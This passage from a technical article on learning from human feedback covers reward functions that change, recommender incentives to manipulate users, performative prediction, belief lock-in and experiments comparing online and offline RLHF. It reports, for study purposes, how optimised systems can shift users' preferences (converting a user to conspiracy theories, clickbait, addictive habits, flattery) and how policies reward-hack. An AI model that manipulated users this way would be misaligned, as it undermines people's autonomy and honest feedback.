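Suppose the developer instead learns Bob's reward function once, at the start, and uses it to score everything afterwards. This seems safer, because the system gains nothing by making Bob easier to please. If the developer happens to learn the reward function of natural Bob, the optimal policy leaves him alone.

But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist at the time, the optimal policy shows him conspiracy theories forever. If he drifts back to his natural view by chance, it will convert him again, against his current wishes. A more ordinary example of this problem, called lock-in, is a therapy chatbot whose developer trains it on a user's initial preferences. If the user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if the user would have come to question them on his own.

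Optimising a frozen reward can also push people away from the preferences it records. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy, but becoming a poet would make him dislike being one. A system that maximises his initial reward will encourage him to write poetry and then keep him at it, even though he loses 10 points a step by his new standards. That loss could be any size without changing what is optimal under his initial preferences.

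Live and frozen rewards fail in opposite ways in one of the paper's examples, which uses a version of the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked*. A person and a robot earn 25 points for each dish. The person also enjoys particular jobs, getting $\theta$ points for each onion they put in a pot and $1 - \theta$ for each plate they deliver. Doing a job makes them like it more, so each onion moves $\theta$ halfway to 1 and each plate moves it halfway to 0.

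A dish needs three onions and one plate, so a person who loves onions can get up to two more points from each dish than one who loves plates. If the person initially cares only about plates, a robot that maximises real-time reward has an incentive to block the plates until the person gives in and learns to like onions. A robot that maximises the initial reward has an incentive to stop the person from trying onions, even when trying one would raise the score.

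So neither live nor frozen feedback removes the problem, and periodic retraining may not either. A converted Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories, so a reward model retrained on his feedback will be up to date but still a product of the old policy. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, a 2020 conference paper, had already warned about learning a reward function while acting. A post by the same authors, *Learning and manipulating learning*, explains that an AI can manipulate even a learning process that starts with a prior belief about people's preferences and updates it on evidence. For instance, a system that learns by asking questions may also control their timing and wording.

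### Longer and shorter horizons

Earlier researchers gave conflicting advice on whether a system should plan far ahead. Some recommended short planning horizons to prevent manipulation, while others found forms of influence that only a longer horizon would discourage. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

They first define a policy as influencing a person if the person's reward function changes differently than it would have under a policy of inaction. There is an incentive to influence if every optimal policy influences the person. This definition includes accidental side effects, so a system need not plan to change anyone.

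A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes 20 conversations to change someone's politics, a system that optimises over five can't learn to do it. A longer horizon also gives the system more time to benefit from influence. It can convert Bob in one step, for example, but gains from doing so only when the horizon is at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two reward functions and deterministic transitions, where the change can't be reversed. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a sufficiently long horizon always creates an incentive to influence.

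The third effect works the other way, because a system with a longer horizon can take account of later losses that a shorter horizon leaves out. Suppose an ordinary article earns a website 2 points and clickbait earns 3, but clickbait leaves the reader disillusioned and unwilling to click on anything again. A system with a horizon of one step chooses clickbait. A system with a horizon of two steps shows the article first, because an article followed by clickbait earns 5 points, while clickbait followed by nothing earns 3. If it plans afresh at every step, it keeps postponing the clickbait and never shows it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

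This remedy works only if the harm eventually lowers the reward. A disillusioned reader stops clicking, but a converted Bob gives higher scores than before, so a system would still be rewarded for converting him however far ahead it planned. A recommender that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also plan far enough ahead to benefit from building addictive habits in its users.

There may be no single range of safe horizons either. In another of the paper's examples, inaction earns 1 point a step, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, scores less than inaction from two to five, is optimal from six to fifteen, and scores less again from sixteen onwards.

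The horizon is separate from the training schedule. A developer could update a model every minute to maximise the next rating, or once a year to maximise a user's ratings over the following decade. More frequent updates won't by themselves remove an incentive to influence people, because the incentive depends on what the updates optimise.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose evaluation counts, all of which have problems. Some resemble existing systems, and others are designed to account for influence from the start.

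| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Optimal policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Convert him, if there are at least three steps | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Convert him, even with one step | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Keep him as he was at the start | Lock-in, or pushing people into lives they come to dislike |
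| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the system | Do nothing | Gives up on improving on that development, and may still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Do nothing | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Give him whatever his current self wants | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
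| Privileged reward | That of one version of the person, chosen as correct | Depends on which Bob the designer chooses | Somebody must choose, and the system may still push the person away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Do nothing | May permit only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF closest to final reward, because people judge a response after reading it and apply whatever standards it has left them with. With a single step, converting Bob scores 100 because the converted Bob does the judging, while leaving him alone scores only 10. Flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of awkward facts could raise a rating in the same way. RLHF also resembles myopic reward when it optimises one response at a time. These comparisons are approximate, and they treat the paid rater and the eventual user as the same person, though they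 are usually different people.

ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal and its most cautious objective. A policy $\pi$ is *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

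Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy that always does nothing. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one that can't be made better for one version of the person without becoming worse for another. Unlike a ban on influence, this would allow a tutor or therapy chatbot to change people in ways that all their possible selves approve of.

For Bob, however, only inaction passes. By his natural standards, each conspiracy theory scores 110 points less than doing nothing, and the converted Bob's enthusiasm can't compensate for that. Inaction always passes, so the rule always leaves at least one option, but that option may be to build nothing.

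Even when ParetoUD permits an action, the action may not seem clearly good. In another example, a man always drinks one unit of water less than he aims to, and the system can raise his target by making him anxious about dehydration. ParetoUD permits some of this, but Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess, because the system gets him to drink the amount he originally wanted by making him worry.

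The rule also needs a definition of inaction. In the clickbait example, the paper counts showing ordinary news as inaction because a simple recommender based on upvotes would do this by default, though it calls the choice somewhat arbitrary. For a chatbot, inaction could mean silence, a refusal, the previous version of the model or a plain factual answer, and each definition would permit different policies.

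*Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends the approach and argues that ParetoUD shows the limits of caution, because requiring a policy to satisfy every possible self makes alignment trivial without a way to evaluate changes in preference. The paper makes the way people's evaluations change part of the target of alignment.

Carroll and colleagues list a related limitation: their model scores what the system does but not the change from one reward function to another. They suggest that adding meta-preferences, which are preferences about how one's own preferences should change, may help. For example, Bob might accept good arguments changing his politics but object to a feed chosen to wear him down. Including such preferences would distinguish persuasion from manipulation more directly than any of the eight objectives. The same problem would arise again, though, because a system that can change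 people's preferences may also change their meta-preferences.

### Where repeated retraining leads

A developer might hope to avoid these choices by retraining until people and model stop changing. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out a theory of when this happens. They call a prediction *performative* if it affects what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

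In their framework, a model with parameters $w$ gives rise to its own distribution of data, $\mathcal{D}(w)$. Each round of retraining finds the model that best fits the data produced under the previous one:

$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(w_t)}\,\ell(z; w)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a data point $z$. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model.

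Suppose a chatbot's users partly adjust to the answers they are used to, so the length they prefer is 100 words plus half the current length. If its answers are 100 words long, they want 150, so the developer retrains it to write 150. They then want 175. With further retraining, the preferred length rises to 187.5, then 193.75, and approaches 200, where users want the length they get.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

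$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data, which limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the KL coefficient) limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. For squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ both equal 2, so the condition becomes $\varepsilon < 1$. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, and the distance from 200 halves each round.

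If users instead wanted 100 words plus 1.2 times the current length, the answers would go from 100 words to 220, 364 and 537, and keep growing. There may also be no stable point. If users wanted 100 words whenever answers reached 150, and 200 words whenever they were shorter, each retraining would switch the length between 100 and 200. The best constant length would be 150, which is 50 words more than users would then want. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) discusses a problem of this kind, with a best model but no stable one.

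Small updates help in some of these cases. Suppose users react strongly against length and want 400 words minus 1.5 times the current length. Full retraining goes from 100 words to 250, then 25, then 362.5, in ever wider swings. A developer who moves only a fifth of the way each time would go from 100 to 130, then 145, then 152.5, and settle at 160. This supports small steps, which a developer could also take in monthly rounds. Small steps don't help when the factor is +1.2, because each one then moves away from the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that repeated small steps converge to the stable point, under a stricter condition on sensitivity.

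Retraining on a mixture of old and new data can also steady the process. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) analyses retraining on several rounds of data at once. Using the latest two rounds multiplies the bound on each change by about 0.87, so retraining provably converges even when people respond somewhat more strongly to the model. Using more than five rounds gives a weaker guarantee than using the latest round alone. The newest data are therefore not always the best choice when people react to the model, although older data help here only by damping the reaction.

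### A stable point need not be the best one

In the first answer-length example, the stable length also gives the smallest error, which is zero. But if dissatisfaction also includes the reader's time, the stable length no longer minimises it. For example, dissatisfaction could be the squared gap between the preferred and actual lengths, plus 20 points per word for the reader's time. Retraining then settles at 180 words, where users want 190 and the total is $10^2 + 20 \times 180 = 3{,}700$. At 160 words, users want 180 and the total is lower, at $20^2 + 20 \times 160 = 3{,}600$.

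Retraining misses the better answer because it treats users' current expectations as given. Cutting 20 words would disappoint people today but lower the length they later expect by 10, and no round of retraining accounts for the second effect. To find the best model, which Perdomo and colleagues call *performatively optimal*, a developer has to predict how people will respond. Fresh data alone don't supply that prediction, even if they arrive every minute.

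The gap between the stable and optimal models is at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L_z$ measures how steeply the loss changes with the data, so the two models are close when people respond only weakly. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point can be the worst possible model, even when the convergence condition holds.

For example, suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2 - zw$ and the data always shift so that $z = 0.75w$. Each retraining sets $w$ to the current $z$, so $w$ goes from 1 to 0.75, 0.56 and on towards 0. Once the data have shifted, the loss is $-0.25w^2$, which is highest at $w = 0$. Every round therefore increases the loss, even though retraining converges.

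Here too, "optimal" means only that the average loss is as low as possible, counting the model's effect on what it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of predicting a biased coin whose bias shifts towards the prediction. With both of the example's parameters set to 0.2, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of one outcome, which occurs 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, but the outcome then occurs only 77% of the time. Its prediction is too high because this makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the average loss by more than the inaccuracy adds. A performatively optimal model of people could likewise reduce its loss by making them more uniform. As with real-time reward, the lower loss would not show that anyone would endorse the change.

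The convergence theorem may not apply to large language models, because it requires a single bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks don't generally have. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's three conditions is missing, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, likewise finds no guarantee without all three. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies the framework to repeated rounds of RLHF and concludes that steady convergence is not guaranteed. The changing data there are the policy's responses, so this problem arises even if people's preferences stay fixed.

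Perdomo and colleagues also don't allow for memory. In their model, deploying the same system at two different times must produce the same data. If a chatbot went back to short answers, users would immediately want what they wanted the last time its answers were that short. But people may go on believing something after the system that persuaded them has gone.

### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a cumulative process that affects a whole population, whereas Bob's case concerns one person. They propose that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs, until a false belief becomes very hard to change.

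Their mathematical model has one AI and $N-1$ users, who all want to estimate an unknown number. The users take noisy measurements, which would eventually lead each of them to the truth. At every step they also tell the AI what they believe and how confident they are. The AI combines their beliefs and broadcasts the result, and the users combine it with their own evidence. They treat the AI as an independent source, although its output partly reflects their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. They then report their updated beliefs to the AI, and the next broadcast leads them to count it again.

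The AI multiplies each user's stated confidence by $\lambda_1$ before adding it to the total, and each user multiplies the AI's confidence by $\lambda_2$. Each trip round the loop therefore multiplies confidence by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this is at most 1, everyone converges on the truth. If it is greater than 1, repeated evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. Chance errors in the earliest measurements then dominate permanently, and the probability of converging on exactly the right number is zero.

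With 100 users, the threshold is $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 0.1$, so lock-in occurs even if everyone discounts what they hear almost tenfold. The group settled on a false value in all 15 numerical runs with the product at 1.1, while runs at 0.9 converged towards the truth.

The theorem shows that the final estimate is wrong, but it does not show that the error is large. An estimate that combines early measurements from 100 people might be close enough for most purposes. The low threshold also depends on the AI adding up its users' confidence. If it averaged their confidence, $\lambda_1$ would be $1/(N-1)$, the product would reduce to $\lambda_2$, and lock-in would occur only if users trusted the AI's stated confidence more than their own. Qiu and colleagues accept that people tend to reduce their trust as groups grow, and that fact-checking and knowledge the AI gains independently of its users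 work against lock-in.

They also simulated the process with written opinions. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum and an authority that summarised those opinions and passed the summary back. The opinions covered four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, and another model scored each opinion from 0 to 1. Opinions on all four topics converged, ending near 0.1 or 0.9, in all eight runs.

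The simulation shows that such a loop can remove disagreement among artificial agents. But Qiu and colleagues had instructed the agents to consult the authority and update their views, and gave them no new evidence about the topics. Simply pooling the group's opinions also doesn't explain the extreme endpoints. On one topic, pooling should have left the average opinion near the middle, but the average rose from near 0.5 to around 0.9. The language model's own leanings, or its way of summarising, may have moved the group.

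### Evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop among real users in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. A language model extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and the researchers arranged these in a tree from general to specific. They measured diversity mainly by how far apart in the tree two randomly chosen concepts from users' messages tend to be. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, and for most of their tests they left out 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use.

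Diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, and both trends were statistically significant. When the analysis included concepts of every kind and kept conversations that looked automated, diversity fell for both models.

The second test used the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. If new versions feed users' own ideas back to them, diversity should start to fall faster after each switch. The researchers looked for a sudden change in the slope of the trend, since most other influences would alter it gradually. On the main measure, the slope fell significantly at all three switches for which they had data.

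The evidence is weaker on other measures. For the last GPT-3.5 update, the change was not significant on four of the five alternative measures, and on one of those four it was upward ($p = 0.06$). Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for the date, language and several features of their conversations. Version updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the association was significant on only two. On the main measure, with 181 users, the $p$-value was 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

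Even a clear drop would have several possible explanations. A new version differs in its abilities, style and refusals as well as its training data, and any of these might change what people use it for. Some users may have moved particular tasks between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The GPT-4 data also have a four-month gap, and with only three switches, an unrelated event could affect the result. The researchers couldn't show that conversations from this website influenced the later models. They assumed that its users resembled ChatGPT users in general, whose data might have influenced those models.

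The measure captures which topics people raise, not what they believe about them. If users stopped asking about religion and argued about one election instead, measured diversity would fall while disagreement grew. People could also keep asking about the same range of topics while their opinions converged. Experiments on people's judgements measure changes in opinion more directly, though usually over shorter periods.

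Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and say they don't yet know why the drops occurred. They propose randomised trials, run either by AI companies on their own chatbots or by outside researchers using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. If only some users received answers that reflected the group's earlier opinions, a later difference between their beliefs and those of other users would be much harder to attribute to a new model's abilities or to that week's news.

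## Training experiments: old data, periodic rounds and continuous updates

The oldest evidence that stale comparisons do harm comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. Christiano and colleagues normally spread their questions over the whole training run, halving the rate each time the agent's total experience doubled. For the ablation, they asked every question at the start, when the agent had learned little or nothing. They used the same number of comparisons, 700 for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game, but the results were poor and sometimes bizarre, including the endless Pong volleys.

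They attribute this to the agent reaching new situations as it learns. Clips from early in training reveal only part of what people want, so the reward model learns only that part and the agent then maximises it. For instance, a Pong agent that misses nearly every ball provides many examples of losing a point and few of winning one.

The ablation probably overstates the danger for language models. By the time RLHF begins, they have already learned from human writing and example answers, so comparisons of their first responses are far more informative than comparisons of random play. The ablation also used a program instead of people to compare the clips, based on the game's true score.

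### Changing only where the responses come from

Language models got a cleaner test in 2024, when DPO's low cost had led many developers to give up generating responses during training. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, kept the preference data and the loss the same and changed only the source of the responses. They used IPO, a close relative of DPO with the loss

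$$\Big(\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l) - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

where $\rho$ is the same probability ratio as in the DPO loss. DPO's loss keeps falling as the preferred response pulls further ahead, whereas IPO aims for a fixed lead. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, which means that $\rho$ for the preferred response should be about 148 times $\rho$ for the rejected one.

The offline version took its pairs from a fixed dataset. The online version generated new pairs from the current policy at every step, and a preference model trained on that same dataset picked the better response in each pair. The online version therefore used no new human judgements, and both versions had the same information about preferences.

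The researchers trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons. They used it to relabel the data before training and to evaluate the finished policies, most of which had 770 million parameters. The four datasets covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots.

A policy that trains longer usually moves further from its starting point, so comparing two methods at arbitrary stopping times would be unfair. Tang and colleagues therefore compared win rates at equal KL divergence from the starting policy. Both online and offline training improved at first and then got worse because of reward hacking, as the policies learned to satisfy their training signal in ways the golden model rated lower. Online training generally had higher win rates at the same divergence, and its best policies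 beat the best offline policies on all four datasets. The lead was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets.

They then tested five possible explanations. One was that online training simply uses more varied responses. To test this, they saved every pair from an online run and used the pairs as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because every update is the same. Training on them in random order used the same responses and labels, but it gave little improvement over ordinary offline training except on the Chatbot Arena data. Shuffling did harm only when there was a lot of it, so a pair seems most useful around the time the policy would produce it.

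This is a problem for any account based on coverage alone, because the shuffled recording covers everything the online run covered. Coverage theory does correctly predict that fixed data can fail.

Another explanation was that the original responses weren't good enough. Tang and colleagues generated new pairs from a finished online policy, which had a high win rate, but training the starting model on them offline improved it only slightly. The theory behind IPO predicts that training will produce a better policy than the one that generated the data. They suspect this fails because it depends on every possible response having some chance of appearing in the dataset. Offline training did better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy, even though that policy's responses were worse.

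Changing the loss didn't remove the gap either. When the policy learned to imitate the winner of each pair, online training still did better on two of the three datasets tested. But with this loss, the shuffled recording did about as well as online training, so coverage may explain more of the gap for some losses than for others. The gap shrank only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters, and it is not known whether it would close at the size of today's leading models.

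### Better at judging, worse at writing

The remaining explanation was that online training benefits from a more accurate judge, but the results supported only part of this. The separate preference model classified pairs more accurately than a policy of the same size, taking the response with the higher $\rho$ as the policy's predicted winner. But greater accuracy didn't make a policy generate better responses. Offline policies reached 60% to 70% accuracy on the fixed dataset, while online policies stayed slightly below 50%, roughly chance, yet produced better responses.

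Suppose, for example, that a policy initially gives each of two responses a probability of 1%. Offline training lowers the preferred response to 0.5% and the rejected one to 0.05%. The policy now correctly favors the preferred response by ten to one, but it has become less likely to write either. The other 1.45 percentage points have gone to responses that nobody compared and that may be worse than both. Tang and colleagues observed this pattern. The probability of the preferred responses fell in all their experiments, most sharply in the offline ones.

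In online training, the pairs contain responses the current policy is likely to write. If the policy becomes more likely to write a bad response, that response will soon appear in a pair and lose the comparison. Meanwhile, the policy can become useless at ranking the responses in the old dataset, because it is no longer likely to write them.

The preference model also became less accurate as the policy's responses drifted away from the preference model's training data. Restoring its accuracy requires new comparisons as well as new responses.

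### Updating after every 64 choices

A Google DeepMind team made those comparisons with a much larger model. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. They used 200,000 prompts on subjects including writing, coding, mathematics and science. For each prompt, the model produced two responses and a judge chose one. The choices arrived in batches of 64, so a full run had 3,125 batches.

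The judge was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scored both responses and used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the scores into a probability of choosing each one. It then picked one at random according to those probabilities, so its choices were noisy, as people's are.

The researchers compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Who writes the responses | When the models update | Which pair the judge sees |
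|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy | Once, after all the choices are in | Two random responses |
| Periodic | The policy from the previous round | Every 25,600 choices, retraining from the start on all choices so far | Two random responses |
| Online | The current policy | After every 64 choices | Two random responses out of 16 |
| Information-directed | The current policy | After every 64 choices | The two out of 16 whose comparison is most uncertain |

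All four fit the reward model to the choices in the usual way. In the two continuously updated versions, each response $Y$ in a pair with $Y'$ then changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\Big(p(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Y \mid X) \;-\; \beta\,\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\bar\pi \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big]$$

$X$ is the prompt, and $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that $Y$ would win. $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the direction in which a quantity rises fastest, so the update makes $Y$ more probable when the bracket is positive and less probable when it is negative. The KL term, summed over the tokens of the response, pulls the policy towards an anchor, $\bar\pi$, whose parameters are a running average of the policy's past parameters. Because the anchor moves too, it slows the policy's drift without tying the policy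 permanently to the original model. Xiong and colleagues had deliberately kept their reference fixed.

The term $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that the paper calls an "affirmative nudge". Suppose $p = 0.9$. Without the nudge, the better response gets a signal of +0.4 and the worse one −0.4. With an illustrative nudge of 0.05, the signals become +0.45 and −0.35, so training reinforces the better response slightly more strongly than it discourages the worse one.

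The earlier online algorithms that the team tried improved for a while and then collapsed. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse, or learning more slowly, limited the damage but gave a worse final policy. Adding the nudge prevented the collapse without slowing learning. The paper gives no detailed account of why such a small term is enough. One possible reason is that pushing some responses down as hard as others are pushed up lets probability shift to untested responses, as in Tang and colleagues' offline runs.

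The information-directed version also selects which responses the judge compares. It adds 100 small networks on top of the reward model, each with different random starting values. They all learn from the same choices, so their predictions converge for familiar kinds of comparison but still differ for unfamiliar ones. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs, and the judge sees the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most.

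If every network predicts that each response has a 50% chance of being chosen, the variance is zero. Because the networks agree, seeing which response is chosen will teach the model little. If half of them predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and one choice will teach the model a lot. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to say whether a comment is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

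In 2017, Christiano and colleagues chose questions based on disagreement among only three reward models, and found that this made results worse on some tasks. The DeepMind version uses many more networks but increases the number of parameters by less than 5%.

### A measured gain of ten and a projected gain of a thousand

Information-directed exploration matched offline RLHF with fewer than 20,000 choices instead of 200,000, a measured reduction of more than tenfold. The periodic and online versions also did much better than the offline one.

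The tenfold gain can't be attributed to continuous updating alone, because the winning algorithm differs from the offline one in several ways. It has fresh responses, fresh judgements, the nudge and carefully chosen questions. It also learns from pairs that no judge has seen, each made up of the responses the reward model scores highest and lowest. Asghari and colleagues developed each algorithm by trial and error to get the best from it, which is a fair way to find a good method but doesn't isolate the effect of the update schedule. Their argument for continuous updating is partly practical. Shorter periods improve periodic RLHF, but each round requires training new models from scratch, which small updates avoid.

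The much larger figure of a thousand is a projection. The team fitted curves of the form

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

where $w$ is the win rate over the starting policy after $n$ choices and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curves predict that a million choices with information-directed exploration would match a billion with offline RLHF. No run had more than 200,000 choices, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond its data.

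The projected gain depends heavily on the exponents. If the measured gain is exactly ten, the projected thousandfold gain implies that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million choices would be about 230. Only the tenfold gain has been observed.

Both numbers count choices rather than computation. Generating 16 responses to get one comparison makes sense if people are the judges and their time is scarce and expensive, but it might not if the judge is a cheap model.

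### Partly online training

If fresh responses help, a developer still has to decide how often to refresh them. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this at Meta in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, using a copy of the model to write the responses, and varied one number, $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of that copy. Offline training never refreshes the copy, while fully online training refreshes it after every update ($s = 1$).

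For mathematics, a program checked the final answers. The original model solved 47.4% of the problems on Math500, a standard test. Offline DPO raised this to 53.7%, refreshing every 100 updates gave 58.9%, and fully online DPO gave 58.7%. The last two results differ by well under the margin of error. Each update used 64 prompts, so the model could go through 6,400 prompts between refreshes with no visible drop in accuracy.

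For ordinary instructions, another company's reward model ranked the responses during training, and GPT-4o was one of two judges in the tests. On the benchmark AlpacaEval, adjusted for response length, offline DPO won 39.4% of comparisons, partly online training (refreshing every 10 updates) won 61.1%, and fully online training won 62.8%. On ArenaHard, a set of harder prompts, the same three methods scored 38.2, 43.0 and 50.4. With the second judge, partly and fully online training scored almost the same on ArenaHard. Across the two benchmarks and two judges, partly online training was close to fully online training in three of the four results.

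Refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable for this task. The training set had only 1,000 prompts, so 100 updates made about three passes through it. The learning settings also differed from those used for mathematics.

These results weaken the case for updating the response-writing model at every step, but they don't contradict the DeepMind result. Meta's partly online method kept training one model throughout, using slightly old responses, while DeepMind's periodic method discarded the trained models after each round and started again. Meta's judges also stayed fixed during training, so the experiment couldn't test whether a reward model benefits from constant new comparisons.

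Partly online training has an engineering advantage because many machines can write responses in parallel between refreshes, without waiting for the latest parameters. With the methods that used fresh responses, outputs grew longer because the reward model gave longer ones higher scores, and the researchers had to correct for length when selecting the final model. Fully online training on ordinary instructions alone cut the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%, but training on both kinds of task together avoided this loss.

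### When older or borrowed responses do better

A model can learn from its own responses only if some of them are worth learning from, as the theory of passive exploration suggests. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point about online preference methods in general.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice ...*, compared training three models on their own responses with training them on responses from a public dataset. The same small preference model labelled both sets. After one round, Llama 3 8B gained 9.5 points on AlpacaEval from its own responses and 3.1 from the public ones. Zephyr 7B, which started with a much lower score, gained more from the public responses (12.7 points) than from its own (5.6). Phi-2, a smaller model, got slightly worse when it trained on its own responses.

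The pattern was clearer in a second round. After training on the public data, Zephyr gained another 12.5 points from its own responses and only 3 from more of the public data. Sun and colleagues propose that models go through two stages, first needing varied examples to learn what people prefer and later needing high-quality examples to refine what they have learned. The practical advice is to start a weak model on borrowed responses and switch to its own when they become good enough.

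The best source may also depend on the task. Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, found that training Llama 3.1 8B on its own responses worked better for mathematics and coding, by 5.7 and 7.0 points, while training it on other models' responses worked better for creative writing and personal recommendations, by about 3 points. Drawing equally on both sources gave the best overall results. One model scored 20.6% on AlpacaEval with the mixture, against 15.2% with its own responses and 14.2% with other models'. Another scored only about 1.5 points higher with the mixture than with the better single source.

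The experiment shows that variety can make up for some distance from the current policy, especially for tasks with many good answers. It doesn't test regular refreshing, because all the "on-policy" responses came from the starting model before DPO began, so they too were old by the end of training.

Training a model on another model's responses doesn't always help. *CroCo* (2026) reports that EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, improved in 10 of 14 settings when trained with DPO on its own responses. With responses from a 3-billion-parameter model instead, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often zero or slightly negative. The paper attributes the difference to which model wrote the responses rather than to their quality.

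Cost can be a reason to train offline even when online training works. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web. When they tried online reinforcement learning, 50 updates cost about $350 in search fees, and each took 20 to 30 minutes. They instead trained an 8-billion-parameter model offline on 33,000 successful searches and 21,000 preference pairs. It scored 26.6 on a Chinese web-search benchmark, slightly above the 25.5 scored by a 32-billion-parameter agent trained with online reinforcement learning.

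But those agents differ in much more than their training schedule. Another 8-billion-parameter agent, trained with online reinforcement learning, scored 31.8. A 30-billion-parameter agent rose from 28.3 to 44.1 when its developers added reinforcement learning, while a third agent gained nothing from it. OffSeeker shows that good offline data can produce a capable agent at low cost, but it leaves open whether further online training would help.

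### How fresh the responses need to be

Researchers working on faster training have measured the effect of delay more finely. Many systems now generate responses on one group of machines and update the model on another, so the responses are always somewhat out of date. The experiments mostly use GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question, and reward correct solutions to reasoning problems. They don't test the effect of changing preferences.

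| Experiment | Updates between refreshes, or delay in updates | Result compared with fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues, mathematics, DPO | 100 | No clear difference |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, instructions, DPO | 10 | Similar on three of four measures |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, instructions, DPO | 100 | Too unstable to use |
| *GAC*, reasoning, ordinary GRPO | 16 | Lower accuracy |
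| *GAC*, reasoning, ordinary GRPO | 32 | Collapse |
| *GAC*, reasoning, corrected GRPO | 16 | 53.7% against 53.8% on one model |

The last three rows come from *GAC* (2026), which corrects the direction of updates to keep training stable. There is no fixed age at which data becomes too old to train on, since the same delay of 16 updates can be harmful or nearly harmless, depending on the algorithm.

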